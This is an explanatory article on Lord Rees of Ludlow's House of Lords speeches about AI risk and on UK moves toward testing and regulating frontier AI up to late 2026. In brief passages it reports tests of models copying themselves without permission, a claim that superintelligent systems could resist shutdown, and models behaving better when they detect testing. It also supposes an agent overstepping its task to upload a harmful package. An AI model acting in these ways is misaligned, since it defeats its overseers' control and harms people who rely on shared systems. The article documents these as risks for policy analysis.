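# Lord Rees of Ludlow on AI risk in the House of Lords

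## Who is Martin Rees, and what had he told the Lords about AI before 2023?

Martin Rees, Baron Rees of Ludlow, is a British astrophysicist and a member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. He sits as a crossbencher, meaning he belongs to no party group. For more than twenty years he has warned that new technology could cause global disasters. He spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) in the chamber in November 2018 and again in July 2023, when peers debated advanced AI and how to regulate it.

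### Career and work on large-scale risk

*Martin Rees*, a profile by the Brazilian university UFMG, lists Rees's main research interests as galaxy formation, cosmic jets, black holes and gamma ray bursts. He held the Plumian chair of astronomy at Cambridge from 1973 to 1991 and directed the university's Institute of Astronomy for ten years. According to the University of Cambridge, he was also Master of Trinity College from 2004 to 2012 and President of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010.

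Rees became Astronomer Royal in 1995 and kept the title for 30 years. The post dates from 1675, when its holder worked at Greenwich on finding longitude at sea. It is now honorary, according to *STFC's Executive Chair appointed as new Astronomer Royal*, an announcement by UKRI, the UK's public research funder. The government notice *Astronomer Royal* (30 July 2025) names the space physicist Michele Dougherty of Imperial College London as his successor on his retirement. Some profiles still give Rees the title.

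Rees's public work on risk goes back at least to *Our Final Century* (2003), a book about the dangers of uncontrolled scientific advance. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Rees co-founded, summarises the book's estimate as a 50 percent chance that humans survive past 2100. The University of Cambridge announced the plan for the centre in November 2012. According to the university's account of how the founders met, the philosopher Huw Price had come across Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn told Price that, when he felt pessimistic, he thought an accident with AI would probably kill him before heart disease or cancer could. Price then introduced Tallinn to Rees.

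Price argued that nobody could predict such an accident with certainty, and that with so much at stake, this uncertainty was a reason to do research. The proposed centre would also cover biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. Rees told the South China Morning Post that the main threats to continued human existence now come from people rather than nature.

Existential, extinction and catastrophic risks are easy to confuse. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, defined an existential risk in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* as one that might wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential risk, though the campaign group ControlAI cites it in the statement it asks UK parliamentarians to sign. A catastrophic risk threatens harm on the scale of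 a severe pandemic or worse, which humanity could still survive.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across all or nearly all intellectual tasks. In 1965, the mathematician Jack Good described a similar idea, an "ultra-intelligent machine", which he said would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a Lords exchange from January 2026 in which one speaker said that both the definition and feasibility of superintelligence were still debated.

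### What a speech in the Lords can do

Rees entered the Lords on 18 October 2005, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Rees of Ludlow*. Ministers hear what he says there, but much of what peers say about AI comes in debates that cannot change the law.

One such form is the motion to take note. The procedural guide in UK Parliament's *Question on motion to take note of the treaty put* describes it as a neutrally worded motion for debating a particular issue "without coming to a decision". Hansard (2023), the official report of what members say in Parliament, records a typical example from July 2023, in which Lord Ravensdale asked the House to take note of the development of advanced AI, its risks and possible approaches to regulation. The motion could not commit the House to any of those approaches.

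A question for short debate is narrower. According to UK Parliament's *Questions for Short Debate*, a member puts a question to the government at the end of the day's business or during the dinner break, other members may speak, and the government replies. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for one on AI on 8 January 2026, in which Lord Fairfax of Cameron was to ask what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. Oral questions are quicker still. The UK Parliament allows up to four a day, within 30 minutes in all, and members can ask the minister follow-up questions.

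In all three, a minister has to answer, but nothing else has to happen. A vote on an amendment to a bill, by contrast, can change the law. The main immediate result of a take-note debate is the minister's reply, and ministers choose which points to take up. A speech may also influence a later inquiry or a civil servant's thinking, but that influence is hard to detect from Hansard.

### The speech of 19 November 2018

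The occasion was *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*, a report that a Lords select committee led by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones had published that April. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee* summarises the committee's main advice as putting ethics at the centre of AI's development and use.

Rees (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, began with the benefits. He called machine learning a "potentially stupendous" breakthrough because it lets machines gain expertise without anyone programming them in detail. AI could already manage traffic flows and electric grids, and it might find better drugs, or a material that conducts electricity without resistance at ordinary temperatures, by exploring vast numbers of options. He said that few people twenty years earlier had foreseen what smartphones would do, and that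 it would be rash to predict the next twenty years of AI.

His first worry was that AI systems are opaque. Engineers cannot always trace a bug in a system, and this matters most when it makes a grave decision about someone. His examples were a prison sentence, a recommendation for surgery and a poor credit rating. People would expect to see the reasons and be able to contest them. He argued that they would be entitled to feel uneasy about leaving such decisions wholly to an algorithm, even with compelling evidence that it decided better than humans on average. His objection concerns what institutions owe individuals, so greater accuracy would not resolve it.

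He then said that records of people's movements, contacts, health and spending would be kept in the cloud, managed by a multinational "quasi-monopoly". Medical researchers might put them to good use, but the internet companies' access to them was already shifting power from governments to the commercial sector. He also listed some threats to privacy that were then fairly new: a stranger on a train who identifies you by facial recognition, fake videos good enough to discredit visual evidence, and a machine with enough information about you to write emails in your name.

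Rees's remarks on the malicious use of AI relied on a February 2018 report to which colleagues at Cambridge and Oxford had contributed. AI could make existing kinds of cyberattack easier, so that more people could carry them out. It could assist physical attacks, for instance with coordinated drones, and attackers could target the software of driverless cars. It could also make misinformation and surveillance more effective. He expected the contest between cybercriminals and defenders to become more expensive for everybody.

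The longest passage was about work. Rees expected machines to take over much of manufacturing and retail distribution, along with conveyancing, accountancy, computer coding, medical diagnosis and even some surgery. Plumbing and gardening would be among the hardest jobs to automate. The wealth would go to a small group of innovators and global companies, so a healthy society would have to redistribute it. He wanted governments to do this by funding many more carers for the old, the young and the sick, and by giving them better pay and status, which he preferred to a universal income. Some of these carers would help people who could not cope with online services, such as a disabled person living alone who has to claim benefits through a website. Without that help, he said, the "digitally deprived" would become a new underclass.

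He therefore asked the minister only whether the government could use the income generated by robots to reach Scandinavian levels of welfare, with the demand for carers fully met.

Towards the end Rees doubted whether people would ever see machines as intelligent beings. A game-playing computer learns from millions of games and a face-recognition system from millions of images. To learn about human behaviour, he argued, a machine would have to observe people in their homes and workplaces, where life moves far too slowly for it. Perhaps nobody would ever overcome that barrier, but if somebody did, machines could have advantages over us because they would think and react much faster.

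The argument assumes that a machine has to learn about people by watching them in real time. Language models instead learn from text that people have already written, which a computer can read at its own speed, so the slow pace of real life does not limit them, at least for language. A little over two years later, the journalist John Thornhill told a committee on which Rees sat that GPT-3, a text generator from the American company OpenAI, was "quite phenomenal" at producing plausible text. That does not settle whether such a system has human empathy, which Rees had said would still be missing.

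He also declined to choose between forecasts. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, had reached its goal several years before its makers expected, and staff at the AI company DeepMind had become even more bullish. Rees contrasted their view with that of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, creator of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, who thought such projections would remain science fiction for a long time. Rees reported that many experts believed AI already needed guidelines for "responsible innovation", but he did not ask for an AI law, regulator or compulsory testing. He said people would expect decisions to be contestable, but did not propose a legal right to contest them.

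It was a rather domestic speech for a co-founder of a centre on existential risk. He used none of the four terms defined above, and came closest to discussing superintelligence in the line about machines' advantages over us.

Lord Henley, a junior business minister, replied for the government. He took Rees's remark that it would be rash to predict the next twenty years as a reason to prepare for a range of possibilities (Hansard, 2018). On jobs, he cited a Deloitte analysis which found that jobs at low risk of automation grew faster than jobs at high risk between 2001 and 2015. On ethics, he pointed to a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. He also warned against early over-regulation, citing the old rule that a man with a red flag must walk in front of a motor car. He did not answer the question about paying for carers, but said that he was short of time and could not deal with every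 point. The House then agreed the motion.

### The committee on risk planning, 2020 to 2021

Rees's next work in the Lords that touched on AI was on the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. The House set it up in October 2020, during the pandemic, to examine how the UK prepares for "disruptive national hazards", and Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom chaired it. UK Parliament's *Lord Rees of Ludlow* lists Rees as a member from 15 October 2020 to 24 November 2021. He declared his involvement in relevant research at CSER and the Royal Society.

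AI came up in a session on technology on 13 January 2021, transcribed in the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021). Stephen Cave, who ran the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, told members not to treat AI as one more item on a list of hazards. He said a committee studying steam engines 200 years ago might have worried about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of war and the growth of cities. Cave wanted the government to start from the outcomes it feared, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI could make each more likely. He added that automating health care or the energy grid might make those systems harder to oversee.

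Caroline Gorski of the engine maker Rolls-Royce distinguished three properties of an AI system. It is fair if it does not reinforce existing prejudice, trustworthy if it keeps behaving as its developers expect, and safe if its results do not harm people or the planet. A trustworthy system can still be unfair, or as she put it, one can have a "reliably nefarious AI". She thought public discussion of safety had hardly begun. Thornhill, the innovation editor of the *Financial Times*, mentioned an American debate over whether to create an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, to approve algorithms before they are used in sensitive areas such as health care and sentencing. He put more weight on adapting existing institutions. He also warned that experts disagreed widely about existential risk from AI, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell at one end and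 Brooks at the other.

Rees's one question was whether AI would drive an arms race between cyberattackers and defenders, and whether widespread expertise in AI would make attacks worse. He had raised the same concern in 2018. Simon Beard, a researcher at CSER, answered that the race had been running for 30 or 40 years with whatever technology was current. Beard said the change AI was bringing was in attacks on the human user, usually the weakest point in a system, because AI could deceive people or find out things about them that they thought nobody knew.

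The House of Lords committee published its final report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021, after hearing 85 witnesses. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* defines an extreme risk as a high-impact event that would cause widespread damage to many aspects of society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. This definition is broader than catastrophic risk and much broader than existential risk, because it includes events with regional effects.

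Most of the criticism fell on the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document in which officials rate threats by likelihood and impact. The committee found it too secretive and too short-sighted, with a horizon of two years. It recommended the following changes, among others:

- a five-year horizon, with an annual refresh and a 15-year assessment for slow-building, unlikely or especially serious risks;
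- planning around the common consequences of emergencies, with scenarios for cascading failures, in which a breakdown in one network spreads to others that depend on it;
- publication of the assessment except where that would directly endanger national security;
- an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer, to set standards and audit departments;
- a yearly debate on the assessment in both Houses.

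The second of these is close to what Cave had urged. Yet none of the report's 59 conclusions and recommendations mentions AI, although the committee had taken evidence on it as a case study. The omission may be consistent with Cave's advice against treating AI as a separate hazard, but it left the government with no recommendation about AI to accept or refuse. Ministers replied in the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022) that they agreed with the "spirit" of the report.

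The Lords debated the report on 12 January 2023. Rees (2023), in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, said the country was in denial about new "mega-threats". He listed engineered viruses, massive cyberattacks, cascading infrastructure failures and accidental nuclear war, but did not mention AI anywhere in the speech. He wanted the government to plan perhaps 20 years ahead, because a two-year estimate of likelihood is of little use when a threat grows every year. He also pressed for a statutory resilience institute, independent of ministers, that could tell Parliament whether their claims about preparedness were true.

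## Which dangers from AI did Rees stress in July 2023?

In January 2023 Rees had spoken about extreme risks without mentioning AI. On 24 July he spoke for about five minutes on AI alone, in a debate that Lord Ravensdale, an engineer and fellow crossbencher, had secured. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released the previous November, had made the subject urgent. Lord St John of Bletso told peers that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, whereas Facebook had taken four and a half years (Hansard, 2023).

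Ravensdale wanted the House to treat the worst outcomes of AI as some economists treat those of climate change, because even unlikely outcomes could do enough damage to justify spending money now. He compared the possible arrival of a superintelligence to the Aztecs' first sight of Cortés's fleet in 1519. Rees covered the whole range of subjects in about 600 words, while many of the other speakers kept to one, such as copyright, health care, weapons or journalism.

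### What he repeated from 2018

More than half of the speech reworked the one Rees gave in November 2018. He repeated the passage on prison sentences, surgery and credit ratings almost word for word, but first asked how humans can "remain in the loop". He also repeated an aside that AI might give China the planned economy Marx dreamed of, changing Marx to Mao.

Rees repeated his earlier remarks on data and power with only a few words changed. He now spoke of several companies managing everyone's records instead of one "quasi-monopoly", and said power was moving from governments to "globe-spanning conglomerates" rather than to the commercial sector.

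In 2018 Rees had named conveyancing as a routine legal task that machines could take over. After ChatGPT he thought legal work in general "especially vulnerable", because the legal literature is vast but self-contained and a machine can digest all of it. He thought plumbers and gardeners were safer because their jobs involve non-routine dealings with the outside world. His remedy was still to redistribute the wealth and pay for more carers, but he now wanted the revenue hypothecated, or reserved for that purpose. He said moving people from call centres and Amazon warehouses into caring would be "win-win", but did not say whether the accountants and programmers on his list would want those jobs.

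Rees gave disinformation one sentence of his speech. He expected ChatGPT's successors to bring the existing troubles of social media "writ large", with fake news, photos and videos, and unmoderated extremist diatribes. He had also warned about fake videos and targeted misinformation in 2018.

In July 2023, Rees did not repeat his earlier argument that real life moves too slowly for machines to learn about people. He said it was still unclear whether robots would be "idiot savants" or would show wide-ranging superhuman intelligence.

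### Extinction, pandemics and networks

In the second half of his speech, which contained the new material, Rees said that year's "excited headlines" quoting experts on human extinction "may be scaremongering". But he called the misuse or malfunction of AI "certainly a potential societal threat on the scale of a pandemic". He was more concerned about dependence on interconnected networks than about a takeover by superintelligence, which he called a science-fiction scenario. A network failure that disrupted the electricity grid, GPS or the internet could, he said, cause societal breakdowns that "cascade globally".

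Rees did not rule out extinction, and the pandemic-scale threat he was certain of was only a potential one. He gave no probability for either. A threat on the scale of a pandemic is a catastrophic risk, not an existential one, so the danger he took most seriously was one level below the one in the headlines. He partly reopened the question in his last sentence, when he asked whether people who become overdependent on robots should worry more about breakdowns and bugs or about "being outsmarted".

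By 31 May, less than two months before the debate, Rees had signed the *Statement on AI Risk* (Center for AI Safety, 2023), which calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it is compatible with what he said in the debate, because the statement gives no probability and does not mention a takeover. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still want governments to work on it. Even so, "scaremongering" is a strange word for a concern he had just endorsed, and he did not mention his signature in the chamber.

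### How a fault in the grid could spread

Most of the steps in the following example come from Rees's other remarks, though he did not work through an example in the speech. A grid operator could rely on an AI system to forecast demand and schedule power stations, and the system might have a bug that shows only in unusual weather.

1. On a very cold evening the system badly underestimates demand. Too few power stations are running, and the frequency of the supply starts to fall.
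2. Some generators disconnect automatically to protect themselves from damage. This leaves even less power for everyone else, more generators drop out, and a large region goes dark.
3. Phone masts and data centres switch to batteries and diesel. When these run out, mobile networks and card payments stop. Engineers now have trouble talking to each other, which slows the repair of the grid itself.
4. Petrol stations cannot pump fuel, so deliveries stop. Rees (2015), in *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, expected supermarket shelves to be empty within days if supply chains failed.
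5. Hospitals run short of fuel for their generators, and rumours spread wherever people can still get online. Rees told the podcast Keen On America that society could collapse within "two or three days".

The next step, from a regional failure to a global one, is the hardest to justify. Unlike a virus, a blackout does not spread to a country with a separate grid. For a global failure, many places would have to depend on the same component, such as a satellite system, a cloud provider or one company's forecasting software. AI could make that more likely if operators everywhere buy the same few models and these fail under the same conditions.

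Backups, spare parts and staff who can run the system by hand all help in a blackout, because nothing is trying to stop the engineers from restoring power. A takeover would be different. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes the contrary case: a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, whereas a superintelligent system could do all three. If that is right, preparations for a network failure would be of limited use against a takeover, because the system could work against them.

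### The argument about extinction in the chamber

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, had argued half an hour before Rees spoke that AI posed a risk of human extinction. He spent nearly all of his five minutes on what might follow if humans created something more intelligent than themselves. Such systems, he said, could solve strategic problems better than human institutions and disempower humanity. According to Hansard, he reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, thought such things might be possible within five to 20 years. He said that two decades of work had produced no agreed method for controlling such a system. He also quoted the statement that Rees had signed, without naming Rees, and asked whether peers would board an aeroplane if its designers gave it a 5 percent chance of crashing.

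The aeroplane question is effective, but it depends on the 5 percent figure, which nobody can calculate for AI as an engineer can for an aircraft. His point about control was stronger. If nobody knows how to control a system more intelligent than people, it is reasonable to worry before anyone has built one.

Lord Giddens, a Labour peer and sociologist, did not "wholly agree" that generative AI threatened humanity's existence. He argued that science depends on social institutions, which machines cannot simply replace. He saw people and intelligent machines gradually merging, with little prospect of going back. His argument about institutions is a reason to doubt that machines could take over the work of science, but it is a weaker reply to Fairfax, since a system might do great harm without replacing any institutions.

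St John had been alarmed to hear on a podcast the day before that half of leading AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that humans would go extinct through failing to control AI. He still rejected the "alarmist approach", saying there was no existential threat while the focus was on narrow AI and general AI remained theoretical. The House of Lords Library (2023) had defined narrow AI in its briefing for the debate as a system built for one specific task that cannot adapt to another. It described the models behind ChatGPT as adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so the technology that had prompted the debate already did not fit St John's category well. His reassurance would also no longer apply once somebody built general AI.

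Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, said later that the existential risk was not "to be lightly dismissed as scaremongering". He did not name Rees, and Baroness Stowell had also used the word "scaremongering" earlier that afternoon.

Lord Clement-Jones, closing for the Liberal Democrats, picked out Rees's main point, overdependence on AI, and called it "a rather new but very clearly present risk for the future". Rees meant that the systems that daily life relies on might stop working. Lord Bilimoria had also included "dependence on AI" in a list of risks that day, and the House of Lords Library had an entry for it, but the Library's entry was about people losing their creativity, critical thinking and intuition. Rees had been writing about fragile networks since at least 2015 and had raised cascading failures in the Lords in January 2023. In July he made AI part of that argument.

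### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Shared infrastructure has since failed several times in ways that resemble the early steps of the example. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds as rising voltage made one generator after another disconnect. Trains stopped and phone networks failed, but operators had restored almost all the supply by the next morning. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business took banking services, apps and government websites in several countries offline for hours. Amazon traced it to two automated processes that interfered with each other and left an address record empty.

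AI caused neither failure. The two failures support Rees's view that networks are fragile and that one supplier's mistake can affect other countries, but they do not show that AI makes either problem worse. Both ended within about a day and fell well short of the collapse he feared.

Cyberattacks are more closely related to the dangers Rees stressed. In a passage from May 2026 that DebateUS reproduces, Tobias Adrian and two colleagues at the International Monetary Fund warned that advanced AI greatly reduces the time and cost of finding weaknesses. The financial system relies on shared software, cloud services and payment networks, and they thought extreme losses from an attack could disrupt wider markets. Such an attack would be a misuse of AI, which Rees had named as a danger along with malfunction.

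The evidence on AI takeover has become harder to dismiss as science fiction. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests frontier models, has tested the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that success rates rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. The institute ran these tests in simplified settings and thought that models were still unlikely to succeed in the real world.

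The two dangers are also less separate than Rees's speech made them sound. An AI agent could ignore the limits of its task and upload a harmful package to a public software repository. Programmers all over the world build on packages from these repositories, so this could cause the kind of cascading failure he described without any machine trying to take over.

### What he has said outside Parliament

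Rees has ranked the dangers fairly consistently. In September 2018 he said in the Carnegie Council's *On the Future* that he worried particularly about "bio and cyber", because whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere. An episode of the podcast Talking Politics about his book of that year summarised his view: real stupidity would remain a bigger concern than AI in the coming decades, although AI could make some cyberattacks much worse.

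He said much the same after the debate. In UK Parliament's interview *Astronomer Royal Lord Rees of Ludlow* (26 March 2024), he worried less about complicated networks "taking over the world" than about bugs in them that would be very hard to deal with. He called a recent breakdown of air traffic control a "mini version" of this. He probably meant the British failure of August 2023, which also involved no AI. The software could not process one flight plan, and both the main system and its backup shut down. He put engineered viruses at the top of his list, since a small laboratory is much harder to monitor than a nuclear weapons plant.

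Later that year Rees sounded more dismissive of the excitement about AI. In *TL;DR Shorts*, a summary of a video probably from November 2024, Kundu reports that Rees found the hype exaggerated and expected progress to level off. Rees compared AI with space travel, which went from Sputnik to the Moon in 12 years and then slowed down. AI has not slowed down in the two years since. On Keen On America, some time after Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, Rees was still "very skeptical" about a takeover.

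One undated podcast suggests otherwise. In a summary published by CSER, the host says he asked Rees why he considers AI one of the foremost existential risks. That is the host's wording, though, and Rees may have put it differently.

His scepticism may apply only to the coming decades. On 1 August 2025 *The Trajectory*, a podcast about what might come after humanity, released an interview with him titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". According to the programme's summary, Rees believes that humanity is a stepping stone to artificial minds that will design their own successors, and that losing our species would not be the real tragedy. He expressed no such view to the Lords in July 2023, when he spoke about the power supply and the internet.

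## How did Rees want AI tested and regulated, and what has the government done?

Rees devoted six sentences of his July 2023 speech to regulation. According to Hansard, he said that "innovative algorithms" need thorough testing before wide deployment, just as drugs need rigorous testing before government approval and release. He said that a few multinationals dominate the industry and could evade AI rules by moving between jurisdictions, as they do to evade fair taxation. He asked how the UK could best help to set up "an enforceable regulatory system with global range", and said it was good news that the government was already working on this.

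This was firmer than his position in 2018, when he had only reported that many experts wanted guidelines, but it was still very general. Rees named no testing body, licence or penalty. He did not say what level of capability should make tests compulsory, or what result should keep a system off the market. He mentioned government approval only in the half of the sentence about drugs. He probably wanted it for AI too, since tests that nobody can act on would not be much like drug testing, but he did not say so.

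"Innovative algorithms" could mean either a bank's new credit-scoring program or a frontier model. Other speakers that afternoon were more specific. Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, wanted rules for AI weapons that covered research, trials, testing and then authorisation before use. Lord Fairfax listed outside audits, monitoring after deployment and incident reporting.

### How far the comparison with drugs works

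The table compares each stage a medicine goes through, from trial to monitoring, with the British arrangements for frontier AI. The last column draws on the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026.

| Stage | A new medicine | A frontier model in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | The maker tests it in the laboratory, then on a few volunteers, then on hundreds or thousands of patients | The developer runs its own tests |
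| Independent review | The regulator examines the results and can inspect the trial sites | The AI Security Institute tests models that developers choose to share |
| Approval | The maker generally commits a crime if it sells the drug without a licence | The developer decides when to release |
| Monitoring | The maker must report suspected side effects, and the regulator can withdraw the licence | Developers have no general duty to report incidents, and ministers have no specific power to halt deployment |

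The comparison works best for an AI system with one job. Engineers could use records of past winters to test a program that forecasts electricity demand, and compare its errors with those of the existing method. An outside reviewer could then check the figures.

A frontier model has no single use, as the committee pointed out. A regulator licenses a medicine for a stated condition at a stated dose, so it knows roughly what success and failure look like. The same AI model may be used to write a school newsletter and to search a company's software for security holes. Nobody can run a trial of every use, but testers can look for a short list of abilities that are dangerous whatever the customer intended, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's systems. Medicines aren't limited to their licensed uses either, because doctors may lawfully prescribe them for other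 conditions.

Unlike a pill, which stays chemically the same, an AI model can also change after release, because its developer may retrain it or connect it to tools that testers never saw it use. Medicines law offers a partial answer. A maker needs approval for significant changes to a product but only has to notify the regulator of minor ones. A similar rule could work for AI if somebody defined what counts as a significant change.

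It would not work well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, quoted the intelligence chief, Blaise Metreweli, as saying, "Released models cannot be recalled". A regulator can at least remove the remaining packets of a bad drug from the shelves. This strengthens the case for testing models before release, because monitoring them afterwards can do so little.

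Lord Kakkar, a surgeon, told peers in the 2023 debate that the medicines regulator had already chosen a different model for AI in health care, setting out a process in 2020 that closely followed the one for medical devices. He said that the rigour of device regulation was "slightly different" from that for other treatments, and asked whether it would be enough to give the public confidence. Device rules may suit software better than drug rules do, since makers update devices too. But the phrase "by analogy with drugs" leaves open how strict the tests should be.

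The most serious difficulty is that there is no agreed measure of safety. A drug trial can compare deaths among patients who took the drug with deaths among those who did not. An AI test can show that a model is able to do something harmful, but not how often it will do so in use. A model may also behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested.

Rare disasters are harder still to measure. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. Monitoring after the drug goes on sale can pick up rarer reactions. That approach is inadequate for a threat on the scale of a pandemic, because the first case could be the disaster itself.

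Testers can look for earlier warning signs instead, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, but somebody has to decide how much of that ability is too much. The committee put the lack of risk thresholds first among ten gaps in British arrangements. It wanted the government to set them, informed by research and accountable to Parliament. That seems right, because estimating a risk doesn't settle how much of it a country should accept.

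Drug trials are a poor guide to testing for cascading failure, the danger that worried Rees most. One patient's reaction to a pill does not normally make the next patient ill, but a model that passed every test on its own could still bring down several grids that shared it. Financial regulators, who run stress tests on many banks at once, may offer a better precedent.

### Could companies escape the rules?

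Rees's comparison with tax is in tension with his comparison with drugs. A company can cut its tax bill by booking profits in another country, but it cannot avoid the British medicines regulator that way, because the licence depends on where it sells the drug, not where it has its headquarters. If AI rules worked like drug rules, a developer would gain nothing by moving abroad if it still wanted British customers.

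An AI company could refuse to serve British customers, though. Apple and Meta both held AI products back from the European Union in 2024 and blamed its rules, although Apple released its products there the following spring. A British licence would also do little about a model that criminals abroad use against a British hospital, or about open-weight files already on thousands of computers. Rees was right that these cases need global rules, but he did not say who would enforce them.

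### The minister's reply in 2023

Viscount Camrose, a junior science and technology minister in the Conservative government, replied for about 17 minutes and named Rees twice. The first time, he said that ministers had met British start-ups and the major AI developers, "the multinational conglomerates noted by the noble Lord, Lord Rees". He did not respond at that point to Rees's worry that these companies would evade regulation.

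The second time was on jobs, a subject that Baroness Primarolo had also raised. Camrose cited a World Economic Forum report in which 50 percent of organisations expected AI to lead to job growth and 25 percent expected job losses. He accepted that there would be disruption, but did not discuss Rees's proposal to tax the winners to pay for carers.

Camrose did not address testing before release, though he came closest when he mentioned "technical standards and assurance techniques". He told two other peers that AI needed global co-operation and that the UK would therefore host a summit on AI safety that year, but he did not say how anyone would enforce what the summit agreed. He indirectly answered another of Rees's concerns when he told Primarolo that the government's principles included a commitment to "contestability and redress".

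Those principles came from a March 2023 White Paper, which left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. Camrose also pointed to £100 million of initial funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce. He called the White Paper a first step and said the government was "unafraid" to go further if necessary.

Lord Ravensdale, who had opened the debate, gave Rees's question more attention than the minister had. In his closing remarks he credited Rees and others with raising the need for an enforceable global system. He connected it to what another peer had called a prisoner's dilemma between nations, in which each country has a reason not to regulate even though all would be better off if they acted together. He hoped for an AI bill in the next King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws, but the speech that November contained no general AI bill.

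### Testing by agreement

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. This gave the country a kind of testing body that Rees had not named, but the institute had no legal right to see AI models.

When the Lords returned to the subject on 21 November 2024, Labour was in office and Lord Vallance was science minister. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records him telling peers that the institute had secured access to models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, both before and after deployment. He said the government would introduce "new, binding requirements" for the handful of companies developing the most advanced models, put the institute on a statutory footing and consult widely on the bill.

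When asked about mandatory safety testing, however, Vallance defended the voluntary model as "the correct one" because it had made big companies want to come to the institute. The two positions are compatible, since a law could require companies to report dangers without requiring them to hand over models. But a statutory footing might add little if developers could still refuse to take part.

Vallance also said that the institute had just shared a detailed report on its pre-deployment tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October. The company could act on the findings before release, but the public could read them only afterwards.

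There is a reasonable case for the voluntary system, because a company may show more to a scientific partner than to a regulator that can block its product, and test methods are changing too fast for Parliament to write into law. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The committee praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Such disagreements matter most, because that is when independent testing would make a difference.

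British drug regulation also began with a voluntary scheme. After the thalidomide disaster, a committee without legal powers began reviewing new drugs in 1964, and the industry's trade associations promised that their members would not market a new drug without its approval. This gave the committee an effective veto, which AI developers have not given the institute. The Medicines Act 1968 then made licensing compulsory.

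### The call for compulsory testing

Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and crossbencher, came close to Rees's proposal on 29 January 2026, in a debate on a possible moratorium on superintelligence. He thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He asked for a consultation on regulating general AI, which should consider the pros and cons of a statutory institute and of "legally compelling AI companies to open up their models for safety testing" (Hansard, 2026), but he did not commit himself to compulsion. He was content with the existing regulators for AI with a specific use, such as in health care.

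Lord Clement-Jones complained that peers had seen neither a consultation nor a draft since Labour promised binding regulation in July 2024. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said that close collaboration with developers had allowed the institute to test more than 30 models and was "the best way to proceed". She said the government was prepared to take further action, but would not speculate about legislation. She did not mention Vallance's promise of binding requirements.

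### Bills and powers in 2026

In September 2026 the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers the bill alongside a similar effort in the United States.

The bill would ban systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or circumvent human authorities, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would also restrict the precursors of such systems, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Rees had asked for tests that a safe system could pass, whereas this bill would forbid one class of system. Enforcing the ban would still depend on testing, because officials would need to tell whether a system had the forbidden abilities. This is a private member's bill,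 and such bills very rarely become law.

Ministers were also moving gradually towards new powers. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. On 12 October, ministers said they would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They would also look at how to identify and report near misses, a step towards the monitoring that medicines already have. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said "We will legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, though a medicines regulator would not leave that decision to the maker.

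According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, ministers went further later that month and tabled a new clause to the same bill that would give them very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. On paper, this would be the closest the government has come to what Rees wanted. But the clause would allow ministers to test models without requiring them to test every model before release, and they would still need some way to make a Californian company comply.

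As of early December 2026, no UK law requires a developer to submit a frontier model for testing or get approval before releasing it, though data protection, medical and other laws apply to particular uses of AI. The committee found in November that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and recommended action on all ten gaps.

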